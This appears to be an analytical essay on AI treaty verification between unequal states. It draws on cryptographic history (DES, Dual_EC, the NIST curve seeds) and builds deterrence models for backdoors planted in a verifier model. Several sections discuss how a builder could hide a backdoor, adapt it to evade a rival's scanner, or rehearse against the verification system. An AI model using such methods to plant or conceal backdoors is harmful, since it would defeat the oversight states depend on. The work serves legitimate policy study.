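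The concern grew after Snowden's disclosures (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds. Solinas replied that he had made them by hashing a humorous English sentence, but could no longer remember it. It was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the sentence. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) includes a prediction that finding it would be a devastating blow to the theory of sabotage, even for people who knew no mathematics.

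There was no sentence. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an unreleased version of the company's model Claude, without mentioning the story about the phrase, and it found the answer in under 30 minutes, as Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises Anthropic's account of the method:

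1. Claude guessed that the seeds came from one of the ordinary random number generators supplied with programming tools in the 1990s.
2. It noticed that in some of the seeds the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 cases, but one common generator always produces it.
3. That generator can run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude traced the seeds to their starting values.
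4. The starting values were clock times. The ones for the main group of curves fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains how to check the result. For P-256, the user starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and draws 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd draw is the published seed. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and reproduced the seeds.

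The match can't plausibly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 8,000 draws for each second, the method could produce only about 500 billion of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible seeds of that length. Anthropic also couldn't have changed the seeds to fit its account, because NIST had published them 26 years earlier.

The same arithmetic limits what the NSA could have done. Valsorda supposes that the agency could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable draws. That gives about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most worrying scheme proposed, by Bernstein and Tanja Lange, needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options, so the finding rules it out.

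The finding does not completely rule out sabotage. Roughly half the usable draws never became published curves, and nobody knows why. In the run that produced P-256, the 876th draw would also have worked. If weak curves were as common as one in a billion, the NSA could in principle have found one, but public researchers would have had to miss the weakness for more than 25 years. Anthropic concludes more cautiously that the finding makes a backdoor much less plausible, which fits the evidence better than Cook's statement that the curves did not contain one.

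### Telling innocence from sabotage

DES and Dual_EC looked alike to outsiders. The government had published both designs in full, the NSA had been involved in both, and experts could see how each could have a trapdoor hidden in constants that nobody would explain. The DES tables turned out to make the cipher stronger, while the Dual_EC constants contained a backdoor. An outsider who either always or never trusted the NSA would have been wrong about one of them.

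Some of the accusers also had interests of their own. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes how supporters of the RSA signature method claimed in the early 1990s that the NSA had put a back door in a rival method the agency had developed. Bernstein, who pressed the NSA about its seeds, had designed a competing curve. These interests don't make the accusers' arguments wrong, but they mean that a treaty verifier could face accusations from a state that simply disliked its verdicts.

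In each of these cases, users had to decide before examination could settle the matter. Public answers came 17 years after the adoption of DES, seven after NIST standardised Dual_EC and 26 after it published the curves. The rigging of Crypto AG's machines took half a century to confirm. The answers depended on researchers rediscovering a secret technique, on leaks, and finally on a new AI model. Two states that replaced their verifier every few years would be unlikely to learn the truth about any version while still using it.

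### What open competitions restored

NIST chose the successor to DES differently, through an open competition. In 1997 it invited designs from anywhere in the world, required the designers to explain their choices, and let rival teams attack one another's entries in public. At the first public meeting, rival cryptographers found a weakness in the entry from Germany's national telephone company. In 2000 NIST selected a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Foreigners had more reason to trust the result because the NSA had not designed it and because dozens of experts with their reputations at stake had tried to break it.

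NIST has also used an open competition to choose signature schemes that can withstand quantum computers. HAWK, the scheme that an Anthropic model weakened in July, was one of nine candidates that NIST had advanced to the third round two months earlier, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic noted that it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The experts had reviewed it in good faith and missed a weakness that a more capable searcher then found. An open competition can therefore reduce the fear that one party rigged the design, but the best-equipped party may still know more about the winner than everyone else does.

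### Claims that are hard to find but easy to check

The strongest party solved the curve puzzle. Anthropic, an American company, used a Claude model that only it had, and the result cleared the NSA, an American intelligence agency. A Chinese official doesn't have to trust Anthropic, Claude or the NSA to accept the result, even though it may look like one American institution vouching for another. A student with an ordinary computer can check it by entering the date, running the generator and comparing the seeds.

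A weaker state can accept claims of this kind from a stronger one because checking them takes much less skill than finding them. The same is true of an attack on a cipher, or of a trigger that sets off a backdoor in a model. The weaker state can therefore use discoveries made by a stronger state, or by a company it distrusts, as long as they are in a form it can test.

Most such claims are accusations, but the checkable claim about the seeds was evidence of the NSA's innocence. That was possible only because the NSA had used a simple procedure that left it little room to cheat. The agency could have avoided most of the suspicion with almost no effort if it had published the clock times in 2000, along with its reasons for skipping some draws. A builder that wants to be believed should therefore keep a full record from the start and make as many choices as possible by a rule that leaves it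 no discretion.

The stronger party still decides what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic released its finding about the seeds within two days of claiming the bounty, but both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of their December discoveries. A weaker state can't conclude anything from the stronger party's silence about another standard or a verifier.

### Where the comparison with neural networks fails

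Cryptographic constants are far smaller than neural networks. The eight DES tables contain 2,048 bits in total and the P-256 seed contains 160, while a network with ten billion 16-bit weights contains 160 billion. A date and a count were enough to explain the seed, but the shortest full explanation of a network's weights is usually the whole training run, including the data, the program and the random numbers.

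Rerunning the verifier's training would not show that the network was free of backdoors. Suppose state A gave state B everything it had used to train the verifier, and B reran the training and got exactly the same weights. B would know that A's records were complete, but the records themselves could contain the source of a backdoor, for instance a few hundred wrongly labelled logs among millions. The procedure used to generate the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves left the NSA about 30 bits of choice, while a training set gives its makers billions of bits.

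A cipher also has a much clearer job than a verifier. Cryptographers measure a cipher's strength by the work the best known attack requires, and Coppersmith's readers could calculate how much each of his rules contributed. No comparable formula determines whether ten medium-sized computing jobs were really one large job, so when a verifier gives an odd answer, the two states may disagree about whether it is a mistake.

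Public scrutiny would also be harder to arrange for a verifier than for a cipher. Researchers everywhere have been free to attack DES and the NIST curves for decades, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works. Publishing a verifier's weights would help a host exploit the model's accidental faults. If the states keep the weights secret to prevent this, they lose the scrutiny of outside experts, who uncovered the problem in Dual_EC.

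## Whether a capability gap makes a shared verifier unstable

A shared verifier is stable if both states accept it, keep relying on it and act on its verdicts. A verifier can be stable without being honest, just as Crypto AG's customers relied on rigged encryption machines for decades. Two states could also abandon an honest verifier because one of them didn't trust it.

The argument that a capability gap causes instability has four steps. The stronger state, A, builds the verifier, and the weaker state, B, audits it.

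1. A can hide a backdoor in the model.
2. B can't rule out that A has done so.
3. A can't prove that it hasn't.
4. B therefore refuses the verifier, or signs the treaty and ignores the verdicts.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, although its parts are familiar from arms control and cryptography.

A can hide a backdoor, because a state that runs its own training can avoid the one route that Kaneko's theorem covers, and B can't rule one out. But both claims would also be true if A and B were equally capable, so they can't explain why a capability gap would make B refuse. The gap matters because it lowers B's detection rate. Stability depends on how low that rate can fall before A has reason to cheat or B has reason to withdraw.

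### Why A cannot prove its innocence

A might offer a mathematical proof that the verifier is sound, but such a proof could leave room for backdoors, as *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) illustrates. In that work, AI agents built programs that check the output of untrusted solvers, along with formal proofs about the checkers. One theorem guaranteed that if the checker accepted a proof that a logical formula had no solution, the formula really had none. It guaranteed nothing about rejections, so a checker with a hidden trigger that made it reject valid proofs would still satisfy the theorem. A checker that copied its input to an extra output channel would also satisfy it. The paper describes these backdoors without building them, and concludes that only a human review of the specification would catch them. Similarly, a theorem about a treaty verifier could rule out false verdicts of "compliant"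 and still allow the false alarms that leak a host's secrets.

Nobody has formally defined when ten medium-sized jobs are really one large job, so there is no specification against which to prove a treaty verifier's model correct.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier task than inspectors of AI systems would have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of inspectors for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, who measured neutrons to tell missile types apart. Trained experts could independently check those readings against objective standards. Methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how a state with powerful AI might reassure its rivals, also describes verifying claims about AI systems as an unsolved technical problem.

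Iraq was in a similar position before the 2003 war, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. It had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996. But it had hidden much of its nuclear programme from American intelligence before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors discovered other concealed work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. When American agencies found no direct evidence of continuing programmes in 2002, they attributed this to Iraq's skill at concealment and concluded that the programmes existed. They were right that finding nothing proves little when a search has a low detection rate, but this left them with their earlier suspicion, which was wrong.

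The United States was far more powerful than Iraq but couldn't trust its own search for Iraqi weapons. That trust depended on America's ability to find weapons relative to Iraq's ability to hide them. A state could likewise lead the world in AI and still be poor at auditing a rival's verifier.

### Deterring a builder that fears exposure

B doesn't need to be certain that there is no backdoor if it can make planting one not worth the risk for A. Coe and Vaynman reach a similar conclusion about arms control in general. In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a military advantage. They argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. Without this trade-off, the two states can always find a level of monitoring that supports a deal, and the monitoring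 never has to be perfect.

An information barrier is meant to remove the trade-off between proving compliance and protecting secrets, because only a verdict leaves the data centre. A capability gap brings the trade-off back, because B may have to let a model that leaks its secrets into its data centre to show A that it is complying.

Cryptographers have a formal definition of deterring cheating without stopping every attempt. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies parties that want to compute a result from their combined secret data without showing the data to one another. Most earlier protocols were designed either for parties that follow the rules or for parties that would cheat even if they expected to be caught. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which cheats if it expects to get away with it. They thought this described many businesses and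 governments. Under their protocols, the honest party catches an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor, though some attempts may still succeed.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the idea to treaties on AI. The rule is that a state has no reason to cheat if

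detection rate × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

Suppose a backdoor would be worth 10 to A, and A would lose 50 if the backdoor were exposed. The threshold detection rate for deterring A is then 10/50, or 0.2. If B's auditors have a detection rate of 0.1, A's expected loss from exposure is 5, so planting a backdoor gives it an average net gain of 5 and the auditors don't deter it. If their rate is 0.6, the expected loss is 30, and A is deterred because it would have an average net loss of 20.

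This calculation assumes that A keeps its gain even if B catches it. Aumann and Lindell distinguish between protocols that let a caught cheater keep what it has learned and stricter ones in which it learns nothing. They note that bank robbery would be harder to deter if caught robbers kept the money. If B finds the backdoor before the verifier goes into use, A gains nothing, and the threshold falls to 10/60, or about 0.17.

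Parties can design a cryptographic protocol to have whatever detection rate they want. In Aumann and Lindell's main protocol, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the same program. The other party picks one to use and opens the rest to check them. If one of ten copies is rigged, the checking party has a nine in ten chance of opening it. With a second safeguard that splits each input into random shares, three copies and three shares give a deterrence factor of one half, and ten of each give about 0.9. These rates don't depend on which party has better experts, because checking an opened copy is routine. Opening a neural network reveals much less, so B's detection rate depends on its auditors' skill, and a capability gap can therefore undermine deterrence.

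### What exposure would cost

A's loss of 50 from being exposed is also uncertain, because A loses very little if B doesn't respond. The American think tank NIPP complains in a 2026 paper that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The paper is hostile to arms control, but even research that supports verification often leaves open how to respond to a violation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, doesn't specify what should follow detection.

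A guilty builder could also call the backdoor a bug. As Cankaya notes, an anomaly doesn't by itself show whether it was a violation or a malfunction, and deterrence weakens if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction. Treating every bug as a violation would soon wreck the treaty, so he wants the two states to agree in advance on how to investigate each anomaly and attribute it to error or malice. Attribution would be hard with a neural network, which can have accidental weaknesses that look much like planted ones.

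Evidence that convinces other countries could make getting caught cheating more damaging. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's method so that a party that catches a cheat receives a certificate it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. A working backdoor trigger would partly resemble such a certificate, although it wouldn't prove that A had planted the backdoor.

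The table gives the detection rate B needs when the backdoor is worth 10 to A. All the figures are invented.

| What happens if B finds the backdoor | Expected cost to A | Rate B needs |
|---|---|---|
| B always retaliates | 50 | 0.20 |
| B retaliates half the time | 25 | 0.40 |
| B retaliates a quarter of the time | 12.5 | 0.80 |
| B can prove A's guilt and other states join in | 200 | 0.05 |

In the last case, even the weaker auditor, with its rate of 0.1, would deter A. A state that can't improve its auditors much might therefore do better to seek allies that would respond to a proven backdoor.

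### When B should sign

B also has to decide whether to accept a verifier in which its auditors have found nothing. Suppose B initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the verifier contains a backdoor, and its auditors never raise false alarms. Out of 1,000 such verifiers, 200 would have a backdoor. Auditors with a detection rate of 0.1 would miss 180 of these, so 18 per cent of the verifiers that passed would have a backdoor. With a detection rate of 0.6, they would miss 80, and the share would fall to 9 per cent.

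If an honest verifier is worth 1 to B and a rigged one is worth −7, signing benefits B on average only if the chance of a backdoor is below 12.5 per cent. Only the state with the stronger auditors should sign. The weaker auditors make so little difference that their state should sign only if it put the chance of a backdoor below about 14 per cent before the audit.

False alarms make a clean audit rarer and less informative. If the stronger auditors also accused half of all honest models, only 400 of the 800 honest ones would pass, and 80 of the 480 models that passed, or 17 per cent, would be rigged. At that rate, even the stronger auditors' own state should refuse.

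B needs a detection rate of about 0.43 to get below the 0.125 limit, but A stops gaining from a backdoor once B's rate exceeds 0.2. With a rate of 0.3, B would therefore reject a verifier that A had no reason to rig, because B keeps its suspicion at 20 per cent whatever A's incentives are. If B knew that A valued the backdoor at 10, feared a loss of 50 and understood how good B's auditors were, it could drop the suspicion and sign. With a rate of 0.1, B would instead expect a backdoor if it knew the same things. In practice B knows none of this for certain, so an honest A might persuade B to sign by showing that it has a lot to lose from exposure.

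A can probably judge better than B whether a particular backdoor would escape detection. Cankaya warns that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the whole verification system and use only methods that have proved reliable. B's detection rate against a backdoor rehearsed this way could be well below its average.

### Repeated audits and random samples

A state with weak auditors might hope to compensate by auditing more often. If each audit finds a backdoor with probability p, and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one of n audits finds it is

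1 − (1 − p)^n,

because A escapes only if every audit fails. With p at 0.1, three audits have a 27 per cent chance of finding the backdoor, which is enough to deter A in the example. Six have a 47 per cent chance, which would also let B sign. Twenty-two would find it 90 per cent of the time.

But audits with the same tool are rarely independent. Suppose B's scanner always detects one kind of backdoor, which makes up a tenth of those A might use, and never detects the rest. Its chance of detecting A's backdoor is 0.1 after one run and still 0.1 after a hundred. The formula works only if each audit has an independent chance of detecting the backdoor, which would require B to use several different methods.

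*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to this for treaties on large-scale computing. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that record signs of activity such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had only a one in ten chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have a 47 per cent chance. Most of these layers would reveal the forbidden training run rather than the backdoor that hid it, but B would then know that the verifier had given a false verdict. The personnel layers could start with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until research has made substantial progress.

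An inspector can also catch violations by sampling the evidence. Cankaya's system records all of a data centre's work and later audits a random selection. He argues that this is much cheaper than trying to block every violation, because the inspector only has to catch one instance. That is true if the violation leaves traces in many records. Suppose the host submits 10,000 logs a year and the inspector can reliably recheck 100 of them. If the host had to use the trigger in 100 logs, the inspector would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of those logs. If the host used the trigger only once, the chance would be 1 per cent, and the inspector would have to recheck 2,000 logs to reach the threshold of 0.2.

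The host can also tamper with the population from which an inspector draws samples, a risk Dresher warned of in the 1962 RAND study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. For instance, the host could split its records into many more logs so that each sample covers less of its activity.

### The dispute over three or seven inspections

In their talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections to allow. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviets offered three inspections in August 1960, while the Americans suggested 20. The Soviets withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans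 were asking for seven a year, and the Soviets were again talking of two or three.

Some participants thought five on-site inspections a year was the obvious compromise. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. President Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress, while Nikita Khrushchev told Western visitors that agreeing to three had used up his influence with his colleagues. The two sides also disagreed about the number of automatic seismic stations and how inspectors would work, so agreement on five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

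Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* supports this, reporting that even Kennedy's own administration was divided over how many inspections were necessary. A treaty on AI would need similar judgements. The limit of 0.125 in the signing example depends on how badly B thinks a rigged verifier would hurt it, and B's generals and diplomats might disagree about that.

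The choice of sites seems to have mattered more than the exact quota. By the sampling formula, if one of 70 unexplained tremors in a year was a bomb test, three random inspections would find it about 4 per cent of the time and seven would find it 10 per cent of the time. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in his *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas where Moscow had few secrets to protect. He proposed accepting three inspections for the whole country and adding either two for the Kuriles or three for the Kuriles and southern Kamchatka. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as a quota of five or six.

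Wiesner's idea could be adapted for data centres. A host that refused extra checks on military computers might allow them at commercial sites with fewer secrets. These checks could catch only violations that the host could commit at commercial sites, but they would let the inspector concentrate its few remaining checks on the sensitive sites.

New research also unsettled the talks. In 1958 experts from both blocs had agreed on a system for identifying nuclear explosions, including small ones. The United States then announced that its later tests suggested small explosions were harder to identify, and that a cheating state could muffle an explosion by a factor of 100 or more by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The Soviet delegation dismissed these findings as attempts to prevent agreement, and American opponents of a ban took them as proof that nobody could verify a ban. The muffling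 effect was real, but Daley points out that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and that each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of an AI treaty could use the proofs about undetectable backdoors in much the same way.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of three inspections, again citing espionage. Within weeks the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor with its own equipment. They left out underground tests. Two states that couldn't agree on a shared verifier might similarly limit only what satellites and spies can see, such as the number and size of data centres.

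### What B gives up by refusing

The argument that B will refuse because it can't rule out a backdoor also leaves out what happens if there is no agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause in AI development, in which two countries, a leader and a follower, can each pause or advance. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and its rival doesn't respond, the country that advances gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6.

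A country therefore gains 0.7 by cheating instead of cooperating. If the rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the cheating country's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. The rule for covert adversaries gives a threshold detection rate of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. At that rate, 68 per cent of secret advances would still succeed, but neither country expects to profit from trying.

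Governments could demand more, but cutting the success rate from 68 to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. In Gan's example, that would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A state that insists on near certainty may therefore rule out an agreement that would have made it better off.

Gan's payoffs are illustrative, and the model assumes that every finding is true, whereas a country relying on a verifier rigged by its rival would get reassuring verdicts whether or not the rival complied. But the comparison with an open race still applies, so if B expects the race to be disastrous, it should tolerate a higher chance of a backdoor than one in eight.

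In a book on arms control, Vaynman finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead states to sign agreements with rivals they had expected to deceive them. These states take a calculated risk but insist on intensive verification. This is evidence that suspicion doesn't always lead to refusal. It doesn't show that such states would accept a weakly audited AI model, because B would find intensive verification the hardest to carry out.

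The threat of retaliation also has to be credible. In Gan's main example, the betrayed country would rather race than wait, because it values racing at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race in response to a secret advance by the follower, so its threat is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. About six months of safety research during the pause reduces the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible.

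If B signs but distrusts the verifier, it can still take a verdict of "not compliant" against A seriously, because A has no reason to build a model that falsely accuses A. But verdicts that clear A lose their value, and an inspector would receive far more of these.

### Whether the leader would cheat, or join

A state that is ahead may have less to gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) measures the stability of an AI agreement by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. By that measure, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning can gain at most 20 percentage points by cheating, while a follower with a 20 per cent chance can gain up to 80. If a backdoor were worth 4 to A instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.08, and even auditors with a rate of 0.1 would deter A.

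The paper concludes that verification would probably make agreements more stable, because cheating states would find it harder to build a large lead. This assumes that nobody has compromised the verification itself, which a capability gap puts in doubt.

The weaker state may have more reason to cheat. In Gan's main example, the two countries would have equal shares of control after a race, and cooperation can last almost 19 months. If the leader would win 60 per cent of control instead, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to advance in secret, so the agreement lasts less than three months. The leader therefore needs a trustworthy verifier too, particularly if the follower hosts it.

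But a confident leader may not want an agreement at all. Daley observes that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader has no incentive to accept monitoring that would weaken that advantage. In June, Treasury Secretary Bessent called the possibility of China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Daley thinks an arrangement for mutual warning, which would let both sides keep developing AI, is most plausible when neither side can be sure of keeping a lead.

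A might also join the treaty, comply fully and still use it to pull ahead. In *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, Averch (1963) argued that a Soviet Union bent on superiority could rationally sign some well-inspected agreements, for example if new weapons were about to make part of its existing force unnecessary. He thought it might be hard to tell such a state from one that wanted stable deterrence. Similarly, a state that had found a way to train strong models with much less computing power could sign and obey a limit on computing power and still gain on a rival without that method, and no audit of the verifier would reveal this.

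### Later tools and stored copies

A builder also has to worry about future audits, because both states could keep sealed copies of the approved model and B could examine its copy again whenever its tools improved.

Suppose B has a 10 per cent chance of finding the backdoor now and, if it misses it, a 50 per cent chance of finding it in ten years. A would lose 50 if exposed now but only 25 if exposed in ten years, because the leaders responsible may be gone. A's expected loss is 0.1 × 50 plus 0.9 × 0.5 × 25, or 16.25. That is more than the gain of 10, so the prospect of future audits deters A even though B's present auditors alone would not. If A would lose only 10 from late exposure, its expected loss would fall to 9.5, slightly less than the gain, and it would no longer be deterred.

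A has some reason to take this seriously, because the truth about several suspected cryptographic designs came out years or decades later. Cankaya makes a similar point about forged records, which would have to survive both today's checks and future zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs can establish that a computation happened as claimed without revealing its data.

To prove that A used the backdoor, B would also need the logs the verifier had read. Storing them creates a risk for the host, the state being inspected. Daley warns that it has to consider what a rival could infer from old data using future systems. In Cankaya's design, the host keeps the data and gives the inspector only cryptographic fingerprints of it. The inspector can later require the host to put selected records into a secure environment for checking, and the fingerprints show whether the host has altered them. This works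 only if the host can't forge a record that matches a fingerprint, so both states would have to trust the cryptography for as long as the logs mattered.

The risk of future exposure doesn't deter a state that expects to have won by then. If a secret training run gave A a decisive lead within a year, B's discovery of the run nine years later would do A little harm. Later tools therefore deter slow leaks of secrets, or small violations that add up over many years, better than they deter a single rapid attempt to gain superiority.

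### Letting the weaker state build

In the examples so far, the weaker state audits the stronger one's model. The roles could be reversed, with B building the verifier and A auditing it. A's auditors would have a detection rate of 0.6, which is high enough both to deter B and to let A sign. B would know that A hadn't planted a backdoor during training.

Using B's model instead of A's would probably make the verifier less effective. Suppose A could build a model that catches 90 per cent of violations if it has no backdoor, while B's best model catches 60 per cent. After a clean audit by B's weak auditors, there is still an 18 per cent chance that A's model contains a backdoor that clears every violation by A. On average, A's model would catch about 73 per cent of A's violations, which still seems better than B's 60.

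That average is misleading, because a government that plants a backdoor probably intends to break the treaty. If every government that meant to cheat also planted a backdoor, B's audit would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and if the audit missed it, A's model would clear the violations. B's own model would catch 60 per cent of them. Even if A halved that figure by searching the model for accidental faults, 30 per cent would still be above the 20 per cent threshold. B could therefore deter cheating better with a mediocre verifier that has no planted backdoor than with an excellent one it can't audit reliably.

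These figures are invented, and no experiment seems to have compared the two arrangements. How badly B's model performed would depend on what the treaty limits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors, who check physical material, don't need to be as capable as those they inspect, but inspectors of AI capabilities do. B could probably build a good model for comparing chip inventories with power bills, but it would have more trouble building one to detect a training run that A's best engineers had disguised as ordinary commercial work.

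B's model would probably also make more false accusations. A might refuse to let a rival's weaker model judge it, especially if each false alarm led to an intrusive investigation. A could offer to improve the model, but B would then have to audit A's improvements, which the arrangement was meant to avoid.

### If the gap grows or reverses

The two states' abilities will change while the treaty is in force. If A pulls further ahead after both states have approved a model, it can't use its new hiding methods on the approved weights, but it can still search them for accidental faults that it could exploit as host. The greater danger comes when the states replace the model, because B must then audit something that A built with its latest methods.

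Suppose B's detection rate starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 with each new version. On the earlier figures, B should refuse the second new version, when the rate is 0.4, although A wouldn't profit from a backdoor until the rate fell below 0.2. News of a hidden weakness elsewhere could end the arrangement sooner. If it raised B's initial suspicion from 20 to 30 per cent, a clean audit at a rate of 0.6 would leave a 15 per cent chance of a backdoor, which is over B's limit.

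Two states with similar AI abilities might trust the verifier more and still find the treaty harder to sustain. If B catches up in AI generally, its auditing will probably improve, but each state will also have less time to respond when the other cheats. Gan models this loss of response time. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and slows down as the gap closes. A follower that is also six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Deterring this second follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the example's prices no agreement is possible.

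Time has a similar effect even if neither state's AI improves. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the follower's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Suppose the treaty promises to detect any secret advance within a year. If the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause and the leader finds out ten months later, the monitoring has met its target, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

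If B overtook A, it might find backdoors that A had planted years earlier. It could expose them or quietly use them, much as an intruder took over the Dual_EC backdoor in Juniper's firewalls. This gives A a reason not to plant any while it is ahead. A reversal would also leave A relying on auditors who were no longer the best. If the treaty had let B build the verifier because A was better at auditing, the two states would need to reconsider who should build the next one.

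## Shared auditing tools and joint building

An equalizing measure is any arrangement that narrows the capability gap or makes the treaty depend on it less. The most direct one is for the stronger state, A, to help the auditors of the weaker state, B, search better. A could give B detection software, computing time, training, and practice models with known backdoors. The two states could also build the verifier together, so that B's engineers could watch A's engineers make each decision.

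States have helped rivals in similar ways before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A would have a similar reason to help B if A's verifier were honest, because in the earlier example B refused even an honest model when B's auditors had a detection rate of only 0.1.

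Helping B is risky for A, because an engineer who knows what auditors look for also knows what to avoid when hiding something. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety and judged research on verification methods and shared safety protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. Detection software probably belongs with the easier areas, but computing time belongs with infrastructure, since B could use the machines for something else.

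### Trusting a tool that the rival supplied

Suppose state A gives state B a scanner that reads a model's weights and lists suspicious features. If A has planted a backdoor in the verifier, it can also make the scanner ignore that backdoor. B's auditors would then have to audit the scanner, and if they lacked the skill to audit the verifier, they might also lack the skill to audit the scanner. They could end up worse off if they relied on the scanner and gave up their own methods.

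Bucknall and colleagues describe a similar danger in jointly developed tools, where a rival could insert a "verification backdoor" and later use it to feign compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. This would give B the help of experts it doesn't employ, but only for tools that experts can read.

Even if A supplied a scanner honestly, it would protect B mainly against accidental faults and against backdoors planted by someone who didn't have the scanner. A could adapt its own backdoor to evade the scanner, as the builder did in the experiment described earlier.

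B can guard against this by developing at least one auditing method of its own and keeping it secret until both states have recorded a fingerprint of the verifier's weights. It could still use A's scanner as a first filter.

If B's auditors use computing time on A's machines, A might watch what they do or alter their results. Confidential computing, which hides code and data from whoever operates the machine, could reduce this risk. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that some leading AI chips already offer it, but warns that the version on Nvidia's Hopper chips is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks and that a capable state might find other flaws. B could use A's machines for routine work, such as processing millions of test logs, and repeat a random sample of that work on its own machines.

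Training auditors requires less trust. B's auditors can quickly test any method A teaches them by trying it on models in which they have planted backdoors themselves, although they can't know what A left out of the course.

### Tools that the weaker state can check for itself

B can safely accept a tool from A if B can check everything the tool does. Such a tool is usually a short program with published code, a device simple enough to inspect, or a program with a formal proof that B's experts can understand. The table applies this test to five things A might supply.

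| Tool from A | How B can check it | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Program that computes the fingerprint of the weights | Read the code and compare the output with B's own version | Little, if the cryptography is sound |
| Program that releases one verdict at a fixed hour | Read the code or check a proof about it | Whether the machine really runs it |
| Short scanner with published code | Read the code and test it on B's own backdoors | Whether A has adapted to it |
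| Practice model with a known backdoor | Enter the trigger and watch the answer change | Whether A planted a second backdoor |
| Large AI model that acts as an auditor | Try any trigger it names | Everything it fails to report |

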